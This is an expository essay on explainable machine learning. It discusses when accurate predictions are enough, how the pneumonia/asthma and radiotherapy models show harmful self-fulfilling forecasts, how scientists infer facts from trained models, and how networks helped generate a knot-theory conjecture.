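A misleading association can still be useful for prediction when a model is used in a setting like the one it was trained in. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make people more likely to be in hospital. Among the hospital patients, older people had a lower risk of kidney disease, because many of them were there for other reasons. A model trained on these patients learned this reversed association and predicted well, with an AUC of 0.80. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the association could be worth keeping if similar hospitals will use the model. The model's predictions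 would be less accurate if a family doctor used it.

A decision that depends only on a forecast can still go wrong if other people react to the forecast. *Performative paternalism* (2025) discusses pandemic models that predict how many intensive-care beds hospitals will need. A manager can order beds based on such a forecast without making it less accurate, because beds do not prevent infections. But if the public sees the same forecast and stays at home, the wave will be smaller and hospitals will need fewer beds than predicted.

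Breiman's attempt to forecast ozone in Los Angeles might have had the same problem. Car exhaust was the main source of ozone, and at the highest alert level the authorities told government workers not to drive to work. The project failed because the model gave too many false alarms. If it had succeeded, its warnings might have prevented some of the ozone they predicted.

### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting meets the conditions unusually well. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was among the most accurate tools for predicting storm paths.

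Prediction alone can be enough when a neural network forecasts a storm's path. Evacuating people doesn't change where the storm goes, so forecasters can score every prediction within days. A family deciding whether to leave needs to know how likely the storm is to hit their town, but not whether the numbers inside the network correspond to winds or ocean heat. The family also relies on causal knowledge, such as that moving inland protects people from a flood, but that knowledge doesn't have to come from the model.

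It is less certain that the model will face storms like those it was trained on. Unusually warm seas could produce storms unlike any in the records, and a good average over one season is weak evidence of how the model would handle them. Unlike the family, developers who want to build a better model also need more than its predictions. "Purely predictive" therefore describes how someone uses a model rather than the model itself.

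### When asthma seemed to protect patients

The pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a lower risk of death resembles other forecasting tools. It came from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

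Their reason came from a different system, which learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk. This rule held in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. Since the rule-based system had learned this association, the networks almost certainly had too.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die when they receive the usual intensive care, but 25% would die at home. The model's forecast of 5% is then correct for patients who get that care. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% will send the asthmatics home, and five times as many will die. The model estimated how likely a patient was to die with the usual care, but the hospital needed to know how likely she was to die without it. Because admission to hospital changes the outcome, the second term in Kleinberg and colleagues' formula is not zero. *Evaluating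 the Impact and Potential Impact of Machine Learning* (2022) argues more generally that using a prediction to inform a medical decision involves an implicit causal assumption.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive, and the model's lower risk for asthmatics is correct for that purpose.

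The researchers could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients, using one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. On another 4,352 patients, it predicted slightly better than a random forest (AUC of 0.858 against 0.846). It again showed a lower risk for asthmatics. It also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received earlier or more aggressive care.

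The asthma case is good evidence that an explanation true to the model can prevent harm even when the predictions are accurate. But the explanation was not enough by itself, since someone had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see that the rule was dangerous. Someone could also have spotted the danger without any explanation by asking how the hospital's decisions would change patients' care, because the forecasts held only if patients received the same care as similar patients had in the past. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, but this is only a partial remedy because no one can tell from records of asthmatics in intensive care how much asthma should raise it.

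### Forecasts that help to bring about the outcome

If doctors had sent asthmatics home, far more of these patients would have died than the model predicted, so its errors would at least have been visible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start to act on its predictions, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before.

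In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers, assuming that half of the patients have each type of tumour and that radiotherapy doesn't help those with slow-growing ones.

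| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes one in ten patients to die within six months, yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. An accurate description of the model, such as "fast growth lowers predicted survival", would not reveal the mistake because it leaves out how each kind of tumour responds to treatment.

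A model's AUC can also fall when doctors use its predictions to prevent illness. Suppose a model correctly predicts that half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half a 10% risk. If doctors give the first group a drug that halves their risk, the share of all patients who have a heart attack falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

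Another common check is whether a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. The radiotherapy model loses its calibration for fast-growing tumours, but the heart model loses its calibration too, for a good reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors kept treatment the same, or they changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

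These proofs cover a simple setting, with two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In that setting, one can tell whether the model did harm by knowing the earlier policy, which way the AUC moved and whether the predicted outcome is desirable. Real hospitals are rarely this simple, but the basic problem occurs in practice. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. A patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction, even if she would have recovered.

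Self-fulfilling predictions make it harder for doctors to learn even when the predictions are right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, the records look the same as if the patient would have survived with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how this could preserve an outdated forecast. If a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the technology then improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out because it never gives them the treatment.

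### No explanation, or only one of the model

Some people who use accurate forecasts work faster without explanations. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) studied three professional analysts who review suspicious orders for an online shop. The analysts took an average of 79 seconds per order when they saw only the order details. Adding the model's fraud score cut this to 51 seconds. Adding explanations as well raised it to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the explanation method, and the increase was significant for two of the three methods.

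The explanations did not significantly reduce the revenue lost to wrong decisions, but they made the analysts more confident. Explanations built from irrelevant features, such as the seconds on an order's time stamp, led to similar decisions. An earlier study with the same analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy, but half of its orders were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality, and it did not account for the value of each order. Three analysts are a small sample, and they saw the explanations last, but practice should have made them faster by then, so it cannot explain why they slowed down.

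The engineers who run a model may need an explanation even when its users do not, but for some tasks the explanation only has to describe the model accurately. Hancox-Li gives the example of checking that the outputs agree with the engineers' understanding of the mathematics. Suppose a software update sends the loan formula incomes in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. For someone who earns $40,000, the income term becomes −0.002 × 40,000 = −80, and the lender approves practically everyone. A feature attribution would expose the fault at once, and the engineers would not need to know why people default.

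An explanation of the model's predictions is also enough for removing unused inputs. If changing a feature never changes the output, the lender can stop collecting it and every score will stay the same, even if the feature is closely tied to default. But the explanation must be accurate about the model. Observational Shapley values can mislead engineers here because they can credit features the model doesn't use.

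### Relying on a track record

Some philosophers argue that a good enough record of accurate predictions can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain, even in medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors, so he puts more weight on careful tests of accuracy than on explanations.

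*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing the output of an opaque computer process if the process usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the software, comparisons with measurements, robustness analysis, expert knowledge, and the past successes and failures of similar methods. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the view to medical AI and adds that a justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor in acting on it.

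Caruana objects that a model can also achieve high accuracy on test data by predicting the wrong things. Predicting a lower risk for asthmatics improved the pneumonia model's score because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. A reliabilist can answer that the model was reliable about patients under the usual care, and that the mistake was to apply it to a different question. That is correct, but it means a model's record of accuracy can justify relying on it only if people know which question the record bears on. The radiotherapy and coma cases are harder for reliabilism because the decisions made in those cases help produce the record.

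The comparison with aspirin has a similar gap. Drug trials compare people who take a drug with people who don't, so they measure what the drug does for patients. A model's accuracy measures only how well its outputs match outcomes, and an accurate model, like an accurate thermometer, may not help anyone recover faster. The equivalent of a drug trial would test the *use* of the model. The 2023 preprint of van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper recommends giving the model to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

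Such a trial could provide the justification that London's argument requires for using a model nobody understands. The result would hold for the treatments and patients in the trial, but it might not hold after a new therapy is introduced or in a different kind of hospital. Hurricane forecasters don't need a trial because people's decisions don't change the storm's path.

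## Inferring facts about the world from a trained model

Scientists often want to use a model to learn about the world as well as to make predictions. A network that predicts crop yields or exam grades from dozens of features has presumably picked up something about farms or schools. Many researchers compute importance scores or response curves and then write about the crops or the pupils, although these scores and curves describe the model. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions that justify this step.

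### Parts that stand for something

Inferring facts about the world is easy with many traditional scientific models, because every variable, relation and parameter in them represents something in the phenomenon. Freiesleben and colleagues call such models *elementwise representational*. In Newton's account of two bodies that attract each other, for example, the symbols stand for the masses, the distance and the force.

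Their running example is a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills. She has real records from two Portuguese public schools, collected in 2005 and 2006. The mathematics data cover 395 students, with attributes such as age, parents' education and past failures. Grades run from 0 to 20. Laura's first model uses only the Portuguese grade:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77x

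Here x is the number of points by which a student's Portuguese grade exceeds the average of 12.55, so a student with 15 in Portuguese should get about 12.3 in maths. Both numbers in the formula estimate something about real students. A student with an average Portuguese grade can expect 10.46 in maths (95% confidence interval 10.05 to 10.88), and each further point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in maths (0.63 to 0.91). Laura can conclude that the two skills are strongly associated, as long as the relationship is close to a straight line and the other assumptions of linear regression hold.

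Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the features. Its mean squared error on test data is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, so the typical error falls from four points to about three. But the network's parameters can't be interpreted individually. Whether a large weight in the first layer raises or lowers the predicted grade depends on all the other weights. She chose three layers because the network predicted well with them, not because of anything she knew about schools.

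Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that close study will reveal a meaning in individual units of a network, as some researchers hope it will. One unit in an image-recognition network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Changing a unit that seems to stand for a concept often fails to change the predictions accordingly, and training methods such as dropout are designed to spread information over many units. Most of this evidence comes from networks that process images, but it still makes it risky to assume that any given weight in Laura's network stands for something about her students. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that such a network represents the phenomenon only as a whole, through the way it maps inputs to outputs. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, likewise holds that deep-learning models represent their targets, but as highly idealised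 models.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two purposes for examining a model's input-output behaviour. In a *model audit*, a sceptical auditor looks for bugs or checks whether the model meets legal and ethical standards. The auditor already has something to compare the model with, such as known correct answers or a rule against using sex as an input. In *scientific inference*, a researcher uses the model to learn something she doesn't yet know, so she has to trust it. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) uses the term "ambiguous fidelity" for the failure to say whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

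The purpose affects which calculations make sense. An auditor may want to know how the network grades a student with three past failures and a 20 in Portuguese, even if there has never been one, because a strange output could reveal a fault. The same output is worthless to Laura, because if no such students exist, there is no fact about them for the network to have captured.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend several rounds of auditing and improvement before a scientist trusts a model. This is sensible, but an audit can compare the model only with what people already know, so a model could pass every check and still be wrong about a relationship that nobody has measured.

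### What the best possible predictor represents

A trained model can at most approximate the ideal model, the one with the lowest expected error. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore begin by asking what this ideal model would output. The answer depends on the *loss function*, the penalty for errors that training is designed to minimise. Suppose five students with identical features score 0, 10, 10, 12 and 13 in maths, where 10 is a pass, and a larger group of such students would have the same proportion of each score.

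| Loss function | Output of the best predictor | For these students |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Average outcome, given the features | 9 |
| Absolute error | Median outcome, given the features | 10 |
| 0–1 loss (every wrong class costs 1) | Most likely class | Pass |
| KL divergence (penalises wrong probabilities) | Probability of each class | 80% pass, 20% fail |

All these outputs are correct, but the average is a fail and the median is a pass, so a researcher who wants to know about average grades shouldn't study a model trained on absolute error, which predicts the median. The 0–1 loss discards the most information. If 10% of one group of borrowers default and 45% of another, the best predictor under this loss outputs "repays" for both groups, so no explanation of it could reveal that the second group is riskier.

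Every output in the table can be worked out from P(Y | X), the distribution of the target among cases with the same features. So if a question about schools cannot be answered from P(Y | X) and the distribution of the features, explaining a predictive model will not answer it, however accurate the model is.

### Five steps from a question to an interval

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a five-step procedure that starts from the scientific question rather than the model. Laura first writes her question as a formula, E[Y | Xₚ], which is the expected maths grade Y given the Portuguese grade Xₚ.

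Next she checks whether the best predictor could answer it. Her network minimises squared error, so its ideal version m would give the expected maths grade for each combination of *all* the features. That is more detail than she needs. She removes it by averaging over the other features, X₋ₚ:

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ m(X) | Xₚ ]

The average on the right runs over the other features as they occur among students with that Portuguese grade, so Laura also needs to know P(X₋ₚ | Xₚ). Suppose past failure is the only other feature, and 90% of students with 14 in Portuguese have never failed a class. If m predicts 13 for them and 8 for the remaining 10%, the expected maths grade is 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 8 = 12.5.

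In the third step, Laura turns this calculation into a method that works on any model. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a method a *property descriptor*. It must give the right answer when applied to the best predictor, and it must be continuous, so that a model close to the best one gives nearly the right answer. Laura's descriptor is the conditional partial dependence plot, another name for the M-plot, which was one of the few methods that assigned no importance to a suppressor variable. The continuity requirement excludes some popular outputs, such as feature rankings, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can swap their places.

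The fourth step is to estimate the answer from limited data. Laura doesn't know the true distribution of the other features, so she averages the network's predictions over the students with a given Portuguese grade. Because some grades are rare, she adds six copies of the data in which every Portuguese grade is 1, 2 or 3 points higher or lower, reasoning that students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. The curve suggests that maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17.

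These copies can distort the answer. A student who scored 11 now also counts as a student with 14, but her past failures stay the same. If weaker students outnumber stronger ones among those shifted to 14, the share of students at 14 with past failures rises above 10% and the estimate falls below 12.5. Whether the shifts are realistic depends on how noisy the grades are, which Laura has to learn from a source other than the model.

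Finally, she estimates how far off the answer could be. There are two sources of error. Write g for the exact calculation, ĝ for its estimate from limited data, m for the best predictor and m̂ for the trained network:

model error = distance between g(m) and g(m̂)

estimation error = distance between g(m̂) and ĝ(m̂)

Suppose the true answer for a Portuguese grade of 14 is 12.5. Suppose also that the network would give 12.9 if Laura knew the exact distribution of the features, but gives 12.7 on her data. The model error is then 0.4 points and the estimation error is 0.2. Averaging over more students would reduce only the estimation error. She needs a better network to reduce the model error.

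Nobody can compute either error exactly, because that would take the best predictor and unlimited data. But their expected sizes can be estimated from how much the curve varies. With squared distances,

expected model error = bias² + variance

while the estimation error consists only of variance, since the definition of the estimate rules out bias. For Laura, the 95% interval is narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, and most of the uncertainty comes from the model error.

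Laura has both grades, so she could average the maths grades of everyone with 14 in Portuguese without using a network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their method mainly for cases where features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, so that the model can predict the missing outcomes. The method can also reduce noise. If the test errors are a fair guide, maths grades vary around the line with a variance of 16.0, of which the other features account for 16.0 − 8.9 = 7.1. With 20 students at one Portuguese grade, the plain average has a standard error of √(16.0/20) = 0.89 points, while the average of ideal predictions would have a standard error of √(7.1/20) = 0.60. A real network adds its own error, and Laura's was trained on the same few hundred grades that she could have averaged directly.

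### What the interval leaves out

An interval that covers both kinds of error is valid only if the learning procedure is unbiased. That is, if Laura could train networks on many different samples of students, their average would equal the best predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this, and there is often reason to doubt it, because many training methods introduce some bias to make predictions more accurate. If Laura's method flattens the curve at high grades every time, the retrained networks will give similar curves, and the interval will be narrow but in the wrong place. Her interval may also be too narrow because she reuses the same records instead of collecting new ones each time.

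The result is a same-source association, since it applies to students like those in the records, who came from two schools in one region of Portugal. Readers may also misunderstand the answer, even when the descriptor is valid. Freiesleben and colleagues list conditional Shapley values as a descriptor for a feature's "fair share" in a prediction. The large credit that these values gave a suppressor variable correctly described how the features jointly predict the target, but a reader could easily conclude that the variable itself is associated with the target.

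Most importantly, the result is only an association. Watson had treated explanations based on realistic combinations of features as insights into causes, and Freiesleben and colleagues correct him. Laura's curve doesn't show that tutoring in Portuguese would improve maths grades, because parents may be helping their children with both subjects.

The same network could help with the causal question under special conditions, but Laura would have to average differently. Suppose that 20% of *all* students have failed a class. Averaging over all students, and not just those with 14 in Portuguese, gives 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.0. This is the ordinary partial dependence plot calculation. It mixes in students who would rarely get a 14, so it answers the question about association poorly. Yet it gives the average maths grade to expect if an intervention set everyone's Portuguese grade to 14, provided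 that past failure captures everything that influences both grades and is not itself a result of poor Portuguese. The second condition is doubtful, since a student with weak Portuguese may fail a class because of it, and Laura cannot tell from the data alone whether either condition holds.

Researchers can also build models to look for causes. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman explains that they must first draw a graph with arrows showing which variables influence which, and then estimate the strength of each influence. Machine learning can help with both stages, but never without causal assumptions. One method he reviews trains a network for each candidate graph and picks the graph whose artificial data are hardest to tell from the real data. In 100 runs on one data set, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times, and it included one false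 arrow 95 times. Buijsman expects similar trouble with graphs extracted from ordinary predictive models and regards those graphs as starting points for research.

### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if they don't understand the model. She thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the opacity of neural networks.

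She starts with a transparent model, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters lie on a board. A counter moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this continues until none has to move. The board ends up segregated, although the rule allows quite mixed neighbourhoods. Schelling had given a "how-possibly" explanation, which showed that mild preferences *could* divide a city. Nobody knew whether they actually do until researchers tested the idea years later and found some limited evidence for it. Knowing which programming language someone used to run the model, or whether they used a computer at all, would not have helped answer that question.

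Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from pictures of moles. Its link to the disease is strong because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is tied to cancer and use it to decide whether to take a sample. The second, called Deep Patient, was trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 diseases. It did better than competing models overall but predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so one can learn little about a patient from the fact that they were tested. The records therefore partly reflect doctors' habits, which makes the model's link to the diseases weaker.

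The third network predicted from photographs on dating sites whether people were gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it reached an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the link to the theory is very weak, because the developers noted that the network relied partly on grooming and on how people pose, which prenatal hormones do not explain.

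The comparison makes a good case that the link matters. It does not show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are opaque and Sullivan doesn't compare any of them with a transparent model of the same phenomenon. The objection to the third network also depends on knowing that it responds to grooming, which is a fact about the model. Sullivan acknowledges that understanding fails if people know only a model's inputs and outputs, but says that saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most, usually provide enough insight. The watermark experiment described earlier weakens confidence in such maps, since they hardly distinguished networks that exploited the mark from networks that didn't.

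### Which details matter

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, object that Sullivan doesn't distinguish between different kinds of detail in a model. Some details matter no more than the colour of the ink on a map. Others are like the connections between places on the map, and can make a difference to the subject even if people sometimes manage without knowing them exactly. Shech and Tamir argue that studying a network's hidden layers can therefore improve understanding of the phenomenon, because it reveals how the network organises the relevant information.

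They also find "link uncertainty" ambiguous, because it can mean that a model lacks an empirical connection to its target or that its data fail to represent the target people care about. They suggest that a model helps people understand the "relationship(s) of features represented by the data". On this view, it is a mistake to expect the model to explain *why* a feature is predictive.

Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what someone wants to know. The programming language matters a great deal for explaining why programs crash, but not for studying segregation. She welcomes the distinction between the two kinds of link and applies it to the pneumonia model, which had a good empirical link but did not represent the risk that the hospital needed to know. She disagrees mainly about the target. Scientists use relationships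 in data to understand the world, she says, and a model leads to an explanation only together with evidence from outside it.

Sullivan is right that relevance depends on what one wants to understand, but this weakens her original claim, since a scientist may need to know about the hidden layers for some purposes. She is less fair when she calls Shech and Tamir's view of the target "model centric". Laura's curve describes a relationship between features, but it is meant to be true of students, not of her network. It is therefore a fact about the world, though not a causal explanation.

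### Mechanism uncertainty

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misidentified what prevents scientists from understanding a phenomenon through a predictive model. Such a model shows that some variables carry information about others. Jensen thinks the obstacle is *mechanism uncertainty*, meaning that scientists don't know which causal mechanism produces these dependencies. She concludes that machine-learning models are phenomenological models, which are well grounded in data but don't specify the mechanism, and that Sullivan expects too much of them as explanations. *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026) also compares machine-learning models with phenomenological models and finds that people can build them with little regard for the theories of the field they are used in.

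Comparing Deep Patient with Schelling's model supports Jensen. Schelling's model spelled out a mechanism but lacked evidence from real cities, whereas Deep Patient draws on a huge number of real records but contains no account of how any disease develops. Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to *predict* schizophrenia from medical records, which is different from explaining how a person could come to have it.

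AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, shows that a strong link between a model and the world is not enough to reveal a mechanism. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, point out that a mass of high-quality evidence connects the model to real proteins, yet the model reveals nothing about how they fold. More accurate predictions wouldn't necessarily help. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when models work with many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms typically produce almost the same relationships in the observed data. In such cases, neither accuracy nor a coherent explanation is good evidence for one mechanism over another. The lender's records were a small example, since either high rents or irregular wages could have produced them.

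Even an experiment can establish a causal relation without revealing the mechanism. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy, a disease that killed many sailors. James Lind showed in an early controlled trial that lemons cured it, and the British navy began to issue them daily in 1797. But Lind did not know how lemons worked, so he could not say when the cure would fail. For more than a century it sometimes did, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made the remedy less effective. The discovery of vitamin C finally explained these failures and also led to a cheap synthetic version.

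Jensen and Sullivan disagree partly about words. For Sullivan, a good link to the phenomenon can include evidence that the causes a model suggests are the actual ones, so she could call every missing mechanism a missing link. Jensen's term is still useful because the two gaps call for different research. If Laura doubts that her curve holds outside her two schools, she needs records from other schools. But she can't learn from more records of the same kind whether the grades go together because reading skills help students with maths problems or because parents help with both.

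### When the model itself needs explaining

Freiesleben and colleagues hold that a scientist who wants to learn about a phenomenon from a model needs an explanation of the model whenever its parts have no meaning of their own. Laura could read her answer directly from the linear formula, but she had to apply a descriptor to the network.

Sullivan asks for less, arguing that people need to know only enough about a model to connect it with the phenomenon, and that existing medical knowledge provides most of this connection for the skin-cancer network. In a later chapter, Sullivan adds that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, not the details of its inner workings.

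Boge and Mosig agree that scientists must find out *what* a network has learned but not necessarily *how*. In their example from particle physics, researchers gave a network additional quantities calculated from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. When they instead removed the information about such quantities from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently derived the quantities from the data, though these tests did not show where it stored them. Shech and Tamir would see a reason to look inside the network here, since how it combines the quantities might also be informative.

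If Jensen is right, explaining the model can show which associations it has captured, but it cannot replace research into the mechanism. Once Laura has a reliable curve, she would therefore learn more from a trial of Portuguese tutoring, or from interviews that show where students go wrong in maths problems, than from a more detailed explanation of her network.

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets the most demanding standard. To understand why something happens, a person must have a broadly correct explanation, accept it with good reason and be able to reason with it. For this understanding to come from a network, the network must contain such an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does. Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather across the globe only slightly less accurately than a leading conventional model, although their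 builders used almost no knowledge of meteorology. A user learns from them that a storm is coming but not why. Beisbart accepts that researchers may still extract information from such networks and use it in an explanation of their own. The networks then need not contain the explanation, but the researchers need other grounds for believing it.

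## Generating scientific hypotheses from a model

Researchers use a network as a source of hypotheses when they extract information from it and build their own explanation on that information. Hancox-Li lists this among the main uses for which an explanation should reflect real patterns. In his example, a readable surrogate of a medical model reveals a pattern, and physicians combine it with what they know about causes to form a new hypothesis. He adds that a hypothesis deserves more attention if it comes from a robust explanation, one that several models share.

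### Hints and hit rates

One could reply that scientists judge a hypothesis by testing it, not by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. The dream was not evidence about benzene, but later tests supported the hypothesis. By the same reasoning, a false explanation of a model could also suggest a true hypothesis.

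This is correct for a single hypothesis that has been tested conclusively, but it leaves out how many hypotheses someone has to test before finding a true one. In the simulated drug-response experiment described earlier, 40 of the 1,000 genes (4%) determined the response. A laboratory that picks genes at random needs 1/0.04 = 25 tests on average to find one of these genes. If it follows a ranking that is right 30% of the time, it needs 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

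Such a ranking is wrong more often than right, so an explanation can be quite unreliable and still save most of the work. But it needs some connection to the real roles of the genes. A ranking without any would be right 4% of the time, like a random choice. One that favours suppressor variables could do even worse, and at 2% the laboratory would need 50 tests. The value of a better ranking depends on what each test costs:

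| Cost of one test | Cost per discovery, random choice | Cost per discovery, ranking right 30% of the time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $250 | $33 | $217 |
| $1,000 | $25,000 | $3,333 | $21,667 |
| $100,000 | $2,500,000 | $333,333 | $2,166,667 |

Suppose the laboratory wants only one discovery and could get the better ranking by spending $50,000 on a second data set. That would make sense if each test cost $100,000, but not if each cost $1,000. Someone who can test every candidate overnight on a computer has little reason to care whether the explanation reflects a real pattern.

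Because tests make mistakes, a positive result is also much more convincing when the hypothesis comes from a better source. Suppose a test confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If 40 of 1,000 randomly picked genes matter, 32 of those pass the test, along with 48 of the other 960, so only 40% of the genes that pass are real discoveries. If the 1,000 candidates instead come from a ranking that is right 30% of the time, 240 true ones and 35 false ones pass, so 87% of those that pass are real.

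### A theorem about knots

A mathematical proof is conclusive, but finding one can take experts months or years, so good hints are valuable. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a neural network helped find a hint about knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and few results connected the two kinds.

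The researchers suspected that geometric invariants could predict the signature, an algebraic invariant that is a whole number. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units on a large collection of knots. It gave the right signature for 78% of knots it had not seen, compared with 25% for a simple baseline, and was never off by more than 2. This suggested that the geometric invariants were related to the signature but did not show how.

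To find out which inputs mattered, they calculated how strongly the network's error L responded to small changes in each input xᵢ, averaged over all the knots:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Three numbers stood out, and their scores stayed high on average over ten retrainings with different random seeds and data splits. They describe two lengths and directions on a surface around the knot, the longitudinal translation λ and the meridional translation μ, which counts as two inputs because it is a complex number. A new network given only these three numbers did as well as the first.

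The mathematicians then combined the numbers into a new quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ)

Re means the real part of a complex number. If λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, then λ/μ = 4 − 8i and the slope, Re(λ/μ), is 4. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope, so this knot should have a signature of about 2. A linear model that used only the slope was also right 78% of the time.

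Their first conjecture was that twice the signature, 2σ, never differs from the slope by more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant:

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Several large data sets supported it, including about 1.7 million knots from a standard census and a million random ones. The researchers then built nearly 36,000 unusual knots specifically to break the conjecture, and some of them did. A revised version added another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius:

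|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Davies, Juhász and colleagues proved this inequality in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021). *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) called it perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory up to then.

The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem would be true even if the attribution scores had misdescribed the network. But accurate scores made the theorem much easier to find, because they reduced about a dozen candidate quantities to three. The first conjecture also shows that a claim can hold across data sets and still be false. Millions of knots supported it because ordinary knots rarely have the property that makes it fail.

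The network's contribution is disputed. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that only two used machine learning. People chose the candidate invariants, thought of the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis argued that ordinary statistics would probably have found the same three numbers, because there were few inputs, millions of examples and a simple relationship. In his view, the network mainly helped to rule out many possible conjectures and pick out a few worth studying.

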